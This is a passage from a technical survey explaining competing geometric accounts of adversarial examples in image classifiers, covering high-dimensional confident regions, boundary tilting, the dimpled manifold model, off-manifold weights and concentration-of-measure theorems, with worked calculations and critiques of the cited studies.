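| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
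| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so in place of a class Salvatore and colleagues used all images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. This threshold is high, since real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a short caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The sampled images still looked like static, and the region for a caption of random letters had the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

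Volume generally grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that a person would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of input space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

The samples show that a network can confidently label an enormous variety of static. However, the region of images with a probability above 0.9 has an intrinsic dimension of exactly 3,072 for every network, robust or not. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously, so every image close enough to one in the region is also in it, and the region contains a small ball around each of its points. The set of all images that people would recognise as cats also has this dimension, because a cat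 with very faint grain is still a cat. Networks differ in how evenly the region spreads, which the participation ratio measures. This ratio is a better basis for the comparison with photographs than the nearest-neighbour estimate, because faint grain would hardly change it.

### Does high dimension bring the region close to every image?

Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified model, in which the region is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. For a random point in the D-dimensional cube of possible images, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is

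(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along each axis. The 1/6 comes from the cube. Two independent random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, so two random images are at a squared distance of D/6, or 512. The ellipsoid cannot reduce the gap in the D − d directions in which it has no extent, and this gives the first term. In its own d directions, the random point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term is what remains of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface.

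For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the range in the paper, R is at least 6. This exceeds √(20/6), which is about 1.8, so the second term is zero. The first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. A random image is therefore √509, or about 22.6, from the ellipsoid, which is almost as far as it is from another random image.

At the full 3,072 dimensions, the first term of the formula vanishes. With semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3, and the formula gives a squared distance of about 11. The paper's simulations give about 50, because a sphere poorly approximates such an uneven ellipsoid. In both the formula and the simulations, the distance falls steeply as the dimension rises.

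That fall also depends on the ellipsoid being large. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions would be at a squared distance of 468 from a typical image, nearly as far as the 20-dimensional set. Every region of confident inputs is full-dimensional in the strict sense, so the distance to it must depend mostly on its size and shape.

The model's distances also don't match those in real networks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but in the standard network that Paiton and colleagues studied, nearly half the test images were within 0.1 of a boundary. A region could fill much of the cube without coming within 0.1 of every photograph.

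### What the starting noise contributes

Each sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make the network confident, the final samples are still almost pure noise, and that starting noise keeps their participation ratio close to 3,072.

The reported values fit this explanation. For N samples of independent noise, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N), slightly below D because a finite sample never looks perfectly even. With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10, against the reported value of about 3,060. For images the size of ImageNet's it is about 130,800, and the reported value for the ResNet-50 is over 130,000. (The CLIP figure of over 135,000 is higher than a million noise images would give, so something in that calculation must have differed.)

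Other measurements in the paper also suggest that the samples from standard networks resemble random noise. The samples contain equal amounts of coarse and fine detail, as static does. Their variances cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

This weakens the paper's second line of evidence. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that regions of lower dimension would be farther from a random image, and found that the squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. But they measured the dimension from the final samples, and the distance from the starting noise images to those same samples. Suppose the search adds a random push to each noise image, always within the same ten directions. If the pushes have a mean squared length of 1, the participation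 ratio is 3,058. It falls to 335 when the mean squared length is 50, and to 20 when it is 600. The measured dimension therefore falls by a factor of 150 only because the images move farther within the same ten directions.

A short move guarantees a high participation ratio, but the ratio can also stay high after a long one. If a linear classifier's boundary is far from all the static, every sample moves straight towards it in the same direction, and the samples remain spread over the other 3,071 directions however far they move. The result for robust networks is therefore the informative one, because their long moves end in a comparatively narrow set of images.

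An appendix partly addresses the problem by starting the search from photographs of other classes instead of static. For the truck class, distances from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from static, and the two correlated strongly across networks. So distance from static is a reasonable proxy for distance from photographs. The appendix does not recompute the dimension from those starting points, which would be the more useful check.

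### Comparing networks of different robustness

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. The paper shows this in plots but gives no correlation coefficients. A smaller set of ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

Some classes in the most robust networks had especially low participation ratios. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Samples from these regions started as noise but looked recognisably like the animals. The starting noise cannot explain these results. However, the main directions in which samples from robust networks vary were hardly better aligned with those of real photographs than expected by chance.

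The trend is consistent in direction but varies in size. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Its frog region still spread almost as evenly as noise, even though robust accuracy had risen from zero to 43 per cent. If high dimension were the main obstacle to robustness, we would expect the region to shrink sooner.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 also makes the comparison uneven. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident on photographs they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often exceed 95 per cent. A robust network's region above 0.9 therefore excludes most real photographs of the class, which would probably make it narrower and farther from static than a standard network's region, even if both networks had the same decision boundary. Matching the threshold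 to each network's usual confidence would remove this effect.

The correlation also does not show which property causes the other. The robust networks are robust mostly because of adversarial training, which changes much else about a network, including how confident it is. Showing that lower dimension causes robustness would require reducing the dimension by some other means and finding that margins grew. Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional regions, which makes the trend more interesting but does not show what causes it.

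### A measurement that does not start from noise

Fort and colleagues had measured such regions differently. They took a training image from another class and searched a random subspace through it for an image that the network assigned to the target class with probability at least 0.5. They then increased the subspace's dimension until the search reliably succeeded.

Two flat sets placed at random in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually crosses a plane but misses another line. So if a random subspace needs at least d* dimensions to meet the region a network assigns to a class, that region's effective dimension is about D − d*. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000, so about 70 random directions were enough to reach any class.

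This supports the claim that the regions are vast without relying on the spread of samples that began as noise. It also fits the square-root rule for random subspaces. If the nearest boundary is at distance 0.1, a random 72-dimensional subspace should reach a boundary at about 0.65.

However, this effective dimension depends on the region's size relative to its distance from the starting image. Suppose the region is a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance L from that image. A random d-dimensional subspace through the image typically passes within L√(1 − d/D) of the centre, so it hits the ball when d is at least D(1 − r²/L²). The effective dimension is then D·r²/L². A ball whose radius is half its distance would have an effective dimension of 768, even though it extends in all 3,072 directions.

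Fort and colleagues mostly found trends opposite to the later result. Effective dimension was higher for wider networks, larger training sets, and real rather than shuffled labels. Among many WideResNets, those with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and to common corruptions such as blur. The exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

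The two papers do not contradict each other outright, because one concerns average performance on corrupted images, the other concerns worst-case perturbations, and they define dimension differently. Together they show that a lower-dimensional region does not always mean a more robust network.

### Why networks are confident far from the data

Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a CIFAR-10 network confident about most random noise. For ReLU networks, high confidence far from the data is unavoidable, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. Their argument follows an input x as it is multiplied by a growing number α:

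1. Each of the network's linear cells is convex, so a straight ray cannot leave a cell and come back. The number of cells is finite, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one cell for ever.
2. In that cell, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants.
3. For almost every direction, one class has the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
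4. The probability of that class is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes, so it approaches 1.

If there are ten classes and the winning class's score exceeds each of the others by 0.5α, its probability is 94 per cent at α = 10 and 99.96 per cent at α = 20. The effect requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the final cell, and identical slopes would be very unusual in a trained network. Rescaling the scores afterwards only delays the effect to larger α. In RBF networks, by contrast, the units hardly respond far from the data, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

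The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and the ray leaves that range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images within it. They scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9 per cent confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped all pixel values to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95 per cent confident about 99.9 per cent of the images. Its average confidence was 82.5 per cent on blurred noise that had not been scaled up, compared with 94.9 per cent on real test images. When they changed each pixel value of the noise images by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible, its average confidence was 100 per cent to the precision reported.

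A network's confidence on images within the pixel range depends on its training. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, and its confidence on such images fell to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. But a search near the noise images still found images with an average confidence of 98.5 per cent. When they applied the same training to the most confident image near each noise image, that average fell to 11.2 per cent. The test error was 8.44 per cent, slightly below the ordinary network's 8.87 per cent.

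This method comes close to the missing experiment on Salvatore and colleagues' proposal, because it moves the network's confident regions away from static without training on perturbed photographs. It also reduced average confidence on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs from 100 to 63.3 per cent. But Hein and colleagues did not report robust accuracy, and a network can become less confident about a wrong label without its decision boundary moving.

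## Does low-dimensional data leave the boundary loosely fixed off the manifold?

As the curve of cats and dogs showed, two boundaries can classify every image on the data manifold the same way and still pass at very different distances from it. Many explanations of adversarial examples start from the fact that the training data fix the decision boundary along the manifold but hardly constrain it in the thousands of directions that lead away. This alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, because a loosely fixed boundary could just as easily lie far from the images. Something must also bring it close, and researchers disagree about what.

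*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) pointed out that only one earlier study had given experimental support for the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Some adversarial examples do lie on the manifold, as *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) notes.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a boundary can separate the classes well and still pass close to every image if it is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

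Their two-dimensional example has normally distributed data with variance 1 along one axis and 10⁻⁶ along the other, so the second standard deviation is only 0.001. A straight boundary passes through the centre of the data, and θ is the angle between its perpendicular and the high-variance axis. A point at distance 1 from the centre along that axis has a margin of cos θ. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of only a small share of the data:

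share of labels changed = [arctan(0.001 tan θ₂) − arctan(0.001 tan θ₁)] / π

Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees reduces the point's margin from 0.99 to 0.16 but changes only 0.2 per cent of labels. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would change about 3 per cent.

Tanay and Griffin attribute fragile boundaries, which can be almost as accurate as robust ones, to overfitting. They built a dataset of pictures whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black for one class and all white for the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM) learned to use the right half and ignore the left. Moving a picture to the SVM's boundary means turning the right half grey, and a person would also say that such a picture is halfway between the classes.

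They then replaced 5 per cent of the pictures with pure noise, keeping the labels. The boundary of an SVM that was allowed some training errors tilted only 3 degrees from the plane halfway between the class averages, but the boundary tilted 87 degrees when the SVM had to classify every training picture correctly. Tiny perturbations that looked like noise could then change the labels this second SVM assigned, even though it was linear.

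The second SVM maximised its margin in input space, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Only accidental differences in low-variance directions could separate the pure-noise images, so moving the boundary slightly farther from those few images brought it close to all the others. Convergence to the maximum margin therefore doesn't guarantee that a typical image is far from the boundary.

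On MNIST 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4 to 83 degrees as Tanay and Griffin weakened the SVM's regularisation, the penalty that discourages it from fitting every training point. Test error was lowest at a tilt between these two values. They suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting, because the perturbations look similar to those for the SVM.

Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation has held up less well than their geometry. It fits poorly with the shrinking margins that Mickisch and colleagues measured. And if boundaries tilted only to fit accidents of the training set, a new network would not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from the perturbations in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin also allow for a tilt that improves accuracy because the low-variance direction contains real information about the class.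 This possibility fits the later evidence better.

### Covering the space around a manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied how codimension (the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension) affects whether more data can determine the boundary off the manifold. Adversarial training in effect trains the network to give one label to a whole ball around each training image. They proved that this uses samples inefficiently, because balls that cover the manifold can leave most of the space around it uncovered.

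The effect is large even for a straight line in 3,072 dimensions. The points within a distance ε of the line form a tube. Balls of radius ε, centred on the line and placed side by side, cover the whole line, but each fills only 2.3 per cent of its stretch of tube. This is because, in so many dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where each ball covers very little of the tube's length. Filling the tube therefore takes at least 44 times as many balls. If the manifold is a flat sheet instead of a line, a ball fills only one part in 1,536 of the corresponding volume, and this fraction shrinks rapidly with each further intrinsic dimension.

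A nearest-neighbour rule avoids the problem. Moving an input a distance t perpendicular to a flat manifold adds t² to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour and its label stay the same however large t is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust on curved manifolds too, given dense enough samples.

So the training data suggest a sensible label for inputs off the manifold, and the boundary is loosely fixed there because of how neural networks use the data. Nearest-neighbour rules on raw pixels are not a practical alternative, though, because they classify photographs poorly.

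### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that training pulls the boundary towards the manifold directly. They describe two phases:

1. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves very close to the manifold. Suppose that it starts above a region containing both classes, so that every image there gets the same label. The misclassified images pull the boundary down towards them, while the others need no correction. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the corrections pull it up.
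2. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly below the images of one class and slightly above those of the other. The network also develops a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, so that shallow dimples are enough to classify each image confidently.

The shortest way to change a label is then to move straight off the manifold, through the nearest dimple. This would explain why the perturbation doesn't resemble the target class, since it is roughly perpendicular to the directions in which real images of the two classes differ.

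Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. In another test, they arranged the two classes in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet inside a cube. The network's boundary lay almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the squares.

These tests use data with only one direction off the manifold, whereas photographs have thousands. The model also predicts that margins are smallest early on and grow as the dimples deepen. Mickisch and colleagues measured nearly the reverse, with margins jumping early and then declining over a long period. This could fit the model if the perpendicular slope kept getting steeper, but then the two phases would predict little about how margins change.

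Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learns from perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels. In their version, which uses cats and guacamole as the classes, the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and labels it guacamole, and moves each guacamole image up by 2ε and labels it cat. The second network's boundary first follows these shifted images closely, then bends back by ε to where the first network's boundary was. The second network therefore classifies the original images correctly.

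But in this picture the original manifold, if it is flat, would separate the shifted images perfectly. It would be a simpler boundary than the dimpled one and twice as far from the shifted images. A network that learned it would do no better than chance on the original images, because they would all lie on the boundary. The explanation therefore works only if training produces the more complicated boundary, even though it is closer to the data. That could happen if 2ε is too small for the network to use height by itself as a feature, as in the experiment with alternating clusters, but the model gives no reason to expect it.

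The model's account of adversarial training is more convincing. In this account, training deepens the dimples, and once they are deep enough, the shortest path out of one runs partly along the manifold, so perturbations should begin to resemble the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to their projections on the manifold. The paper's own explanation, that adversarial training stops the boundary from tilting along low-variance directions, predicts the same result.

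Deeper dimples also require the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. Walter et al. (2026) similarly conclude in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that the loss must curve sharply away from the manifold for a network to be robust beyond a small neighbourhood. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. This fits Shamir and colleagues' description of vast regions above and below the manifold where the network confidently labels images that don't look like either class.

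### Weights that training never changes

When the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, it is possible to prove that training leaves part of the network untouched. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi did this in 2023, in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their networks have one hidden layer, and the data lie in a linear subspace, which is a flat set through the origin. The mechanism has three steps:

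1. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's weights is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. It therefore lies in the data subspace.
2. Gradient descent changes only the part of the weights inside the subspace. The part at right angles to it keeps its random starting value for ever.
3. That part has no effect on the training inputs, because its product with each of them is zero. It does affect the score as soon as a perturbation leaves the subspace.

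For a rough estimate, suppose the data lie in a 30-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional input space. The network has m units, half of them active, with output weights of ±1/√m and starting weights drawn with standard deviation 1/√3072. The parts of the active units' starting weights that lie off the subspace, which training leaves in place, then add up to a slope of about 0.7. If that slope stays constant, an input with a lead of 1 is only about 1.4 from the boundary. By comparison, a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 30 from the origin.

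The proof also shows two ways to reduce the problem. One is to use smaller initial weights. Making them ten times smaller also makes the leftover slope ten times smaller. The other is weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. The loss gradient can offset this shrinkage only inside the subspace, so the part of the weights outside it decays exponentially. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, about 2 per cent of that part would remain after 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

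Image classifiers are routinely trained with weight decay and are still fragile, so leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the main reason for their fragility. The theorem also requires the data to lie in a flat subspace. Low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee this, since even a one-dimensional curve can wind through all 3,072 dimensions. MNIST does have flat directions, because some pixels near the edge are always black, but Tanay and Griffin's SVM never tilted along them because it has no random starting weights to retain.

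Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, relate adversarial vulnerability to the size of the gap between the ambient dimension and the data's intrinsic dimension. They distinguish on-manifold attacks, which people can perceive, from imperceptible off-manifold attacks, and argue that the gap naturally makes off-manifold attacks possible. Their proof is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The gap need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, but it makes a network trained in the standard way more vulnerable off the manifold.

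*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* gives more direct evidence by inserting extra pixels into each image. It traces the resulting vulnerability almost entirely to those pixels, and resetting them to their training values before classification neutralised the attacks. However, training created steep slopes along the new directions as it raised accuracy, whereas in Melamed and colleagues' proof training leaves the slopes unchanged. Training can create these slopes if the extra pixels have fixed nonzero values, because the data then lie in a flat set that does not contain the origin, and the new weights receive a gradient.

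Resetting the pixels works because the experimenter knows which ones are redundant and what their values should be. Nobody has that information for photographs.

### When the classes overlap along the manifold

Reducing the dimension of the input before classification has not made networks as robust as we would expect if unused directions were the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, suggest that the low-variance directions are not redundant, because a classifier needs them to tell classes apart when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. They use "on-manifold" for the high-variance directions and "off-manifold" for subtle features with little variance.

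Suppose a network has to distinguish birds from insects. Body shape and colour vary greatly between pictures and are enough to classify most of them. But a hummingbird hovering at a flower looks much like a hawk moth, and the most reliable difference may be the antennae, which cover only a few pixels. Discarding such details would make some birds and insects impossible to tell apart.

Gradient descent learns these details slowly. In a linear model, the curvature of the loss along a direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. A single step size has to serve every direction, and if it is much larger than one divided by the greatest curvature, training becomes unstable. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation along the manifold and σ₂ the smaller one off it. Each step then removes only a fraction of about (σ₂/σ₁)² of the remaining error in the low-variance direction,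 so

steps needed off the manifold ÷ steps needed along it ≈ (σ₁/σ₂)²

If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, learning the subtle feature takes about 10,000 times as many steps. When only a few examples overlap, the loss is low long before then, so training appears to have finished.

Haldar and colleagues formalise this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. Their analysis has to keep the weights bounded, because on separable data they would otherwise grow without limit. They recommend second-order optimisers, which use the curvature of the loss to take longer steps in flatter directions, so the network learns both kinds of feature at similar speeds.

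The same reasoning suggests why adversarial training works. Perturbing the images makes them vary more off the manifold, which raises σ₂ and speeds up learning there.

### Would learning the subtle features help?

Even perfect convergence to the maximum-margin boundary can make a classifier more fragile. Suppose a shape score is +1 for 90 per cent of birds and −0.2 for the rest, which look like insects. For insects, the signs are reversed. An antenna score is +0.1 for every bird and −0.1 for every insect. The table compares a boundary that uses only the shape score with the maximum-margin boundary, which uses only the antenna score.

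| | Shape score only | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 90% | 100% |
| Margin of correctly classified inputs | 1 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy, perturbations up to 0.05 | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, perturbations up to 0.5 | 90% | 0% |

Learning the subtle feature corrects the errors and makes the classifier more robust to very small perturbations. It also makes the classifier much less robust to larger ones, because the boundary is now only 0.1 from every input. Whether convergence improves robustness therefore depends on how far apart the classes are along the low-variance directions, compared with the size of the perturbations that matter.

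Giving low-variance directions equal weight can make a classifier sensitive to tiny perturbations, as Tanay and Griffin's results on MNIST show. They whitened the images before training an SVM, rescaling the directions of variation so that all had the same variance. For a linear model, a second-order optimiser has much the same effect on learning. The SVM had a test error of only 1.5 per cent, but its boundary was almost at right angles to the plane halfway between the class averages, and perturbations with a length of order 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change its labels. That length is so small partly because rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them.

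### Do the measured gains survive strong attacks?

In experiments with real networks, Haldar and colleagues report that long training or second-order optimisation significantly improves robustness, even without adversarial training. In their early results, small convolutional networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data with a second-order version of Adam reached a robust accuracy of about 80 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with ordinary Adam gave about 60 per cent at 8/255, where the standard network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores zero.

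The attack behind these early figures was weak. It used projected gradient descent from a single start, with a step size of 2/255 and just enough steps to reach the perturbation limit (four for CIFAR-10). An attack this short can easily miss a nearby boundary.

Very long training also causes problems for any attack that follows the gradient of the usual loss. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes, so further training mostly increased the leads, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as the leads grow. At a lead of 100, the gradient contains a factor of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic and may round to zero. If it does, the attack stops moving, and the image counts as robust even though the boundary has not moved.

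This would make robust accuracy appear to rise throughout training, and to rise faster with an optimiser that increases the leads faster, as the experiments found. It might also explain why Haldar and colleagues found that batch normalisation suppressed the gains. Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit's outputs to a standard spread, which could slow the growth of the leads. They attribute the suppression to its implicit bias towards a uniform margin, in which all training points have the same lead, rather than the maximum margin.

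Telling these explanations apart requires an attack that does not depend on the size of the scores. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, includes one that divides the leads by the spread of the scores and another that uses no gradients. DeepFool would also help, because scaling all the scores doesn't affect it. The margins that Mickisch and colleagues measured with DeepFool do not settle the question, since their networks may not have trained long enough to show a late recovery.

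## Does high dimension make small margins unavoidable?

Most of the explanations so far trace small margins to the training data or to how networks learn from it. Several papers from 2018 start from the geometry of the input space instead. They prove that if inputs spread out evenly enough in many dimensions, then for any classifier with a modest error rate, whatever its architecture or training, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

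### Why most of a sphere lies near its equator

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with any direction chosen as north, a random point is typically only about 1/√n above or below the equator. A random direction is almost at right angles to a linear classifier's weights for the same reason. In three dimensions this distance is 0.58, and points at every latitude are common. In 500 dimensions it is 0.045, and 99.7 per cent of the sphere lies within 0.13 of the equator. Since any direction can be north, the same is true of every other equator.

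Suppose a classifier on the unit sphere in n = 500 dimensions is wrong only on a cap around the north pole, and the cap covers 0.1 per cent of the sphere. In high dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is nearly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1 per cent of the time, so the cap begins at a height of about 3.09/√500, or 0.14. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.14 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

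A cap is the best case. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least room around them, shows that no other error region of the same size is farther from the rest of the sphere on average. This gives

average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09). The distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in 10 million only raises it from 0.14 to 0.23. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure: in such a space, almost every point is close to any set that is not extremely small.

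### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the label identifies the sphere.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on the sphere, which is part of the data manifold, so a boundary that is poorly constrained off the manifold cannot explain these adversarial examples.

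The researchers then trained 60 networks, using three architectures and different amounts of data. Whenever errors were common enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters showed much the same relationship between error rate and distance as a far simpler one.

The simpler network's decision boundary is exactly an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than about 10⁻¹¹. A typical point has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of coefficients that are too large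 and too small cancel out. But an adversary can shift the length into the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

With 50 million training points, the same architecture learned a perfect boundary, and the adversarial examples disappeared. The theorem therefore makes small distances unavoidable on this data only for a classifier that still has errors. Avoiding every error can be difficult. When Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution, further training lowered its average loss but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps.

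They also checked whether a similar bound could hold for MNIST, by constructing an error region as far as possible from most digits. They took the direction in which the images vary most and counted the 1 per cent of images at its far end as errors. The average distance from a test image to this region was 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4 per cent. The error rate alone therefore does not force the ordinary network's errors to be so close to the digits. Points on the sphere vary equally in every direction, but digits vary much more in some directions than in others, which leaves room for errors far from most digits.

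### General theorems and their assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved from the sphere to the cube of all possible images. Their theorem has two conditions. The classifier must assign class c to no more than half of the cube, and the density of the class must never exceed some number U, where a uniform spread over the whole cube has density 1. Then, for a random input from the class, the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its label within an ℓ₂ distance of ε, with probability at least

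1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent used here, since the original statement mistakenly has 2π in place of π.

The proof resembles the argument for the sphere. The other labels fill at least half of the cube, so the points within ε of them fill nearly all of it. An input of class c is safe only in the tiny volume that remains, and U limits how much of the class can be there. If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at least 98 per cent of its inputs are within a distance of 1 of a different label. By comparison, two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart in 3,072 dimensions.

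Photographs do not fill the cube in this way. Suppose a class occupies a 3,072-dimensional box with sides of length one half. Its volume is 2⁻³⁰⁷², so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection in geometric terms. Most of a high-dimensional region's volume is near its edge, but if natural images are all near the middle of their region, they can still be far from the boundary.

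The theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, whose boundary lies exactly where the true class changes. In that case, the nearby input with a different label belongs to a different class, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) count a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong, so their result applies only to classifiers that make some errors. It holds in any concentrated space, where most inputs are close to every set that holds at least half of the probability. If the error rate is a fixed share such as 1 per cent, a short move from the error region reaches half of all inputs, and another short move reaches nearly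 all the rest.

Inputs with n independent coordinates form a concentrated space when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. An adversary then needs to change only on the order of √n coordinates, which is about 55 out of 3,072 if the unknown constant is 1. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the space of images is concentrated.

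### Errors in random noise

The distribution of natural images is unknown, but the distribution of random noise added to one image is known exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this fact to apply the geometry to real networks.

Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance d from an image, and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. As in the linear example, the noise shifts the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The label changes when the shift towards the boundary exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Solving for the distance gives

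d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance d to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The formula does not include the number of dimensions n, but the length of the noise, about σ√n, grows with it. For a CIFAR-10 image the noise has length 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the boundary. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values it has length 39, or 167 times the distance. A network can therefore label 99 per cent of very noisy copies correctly and still have a boundary at a distance of 0.23.

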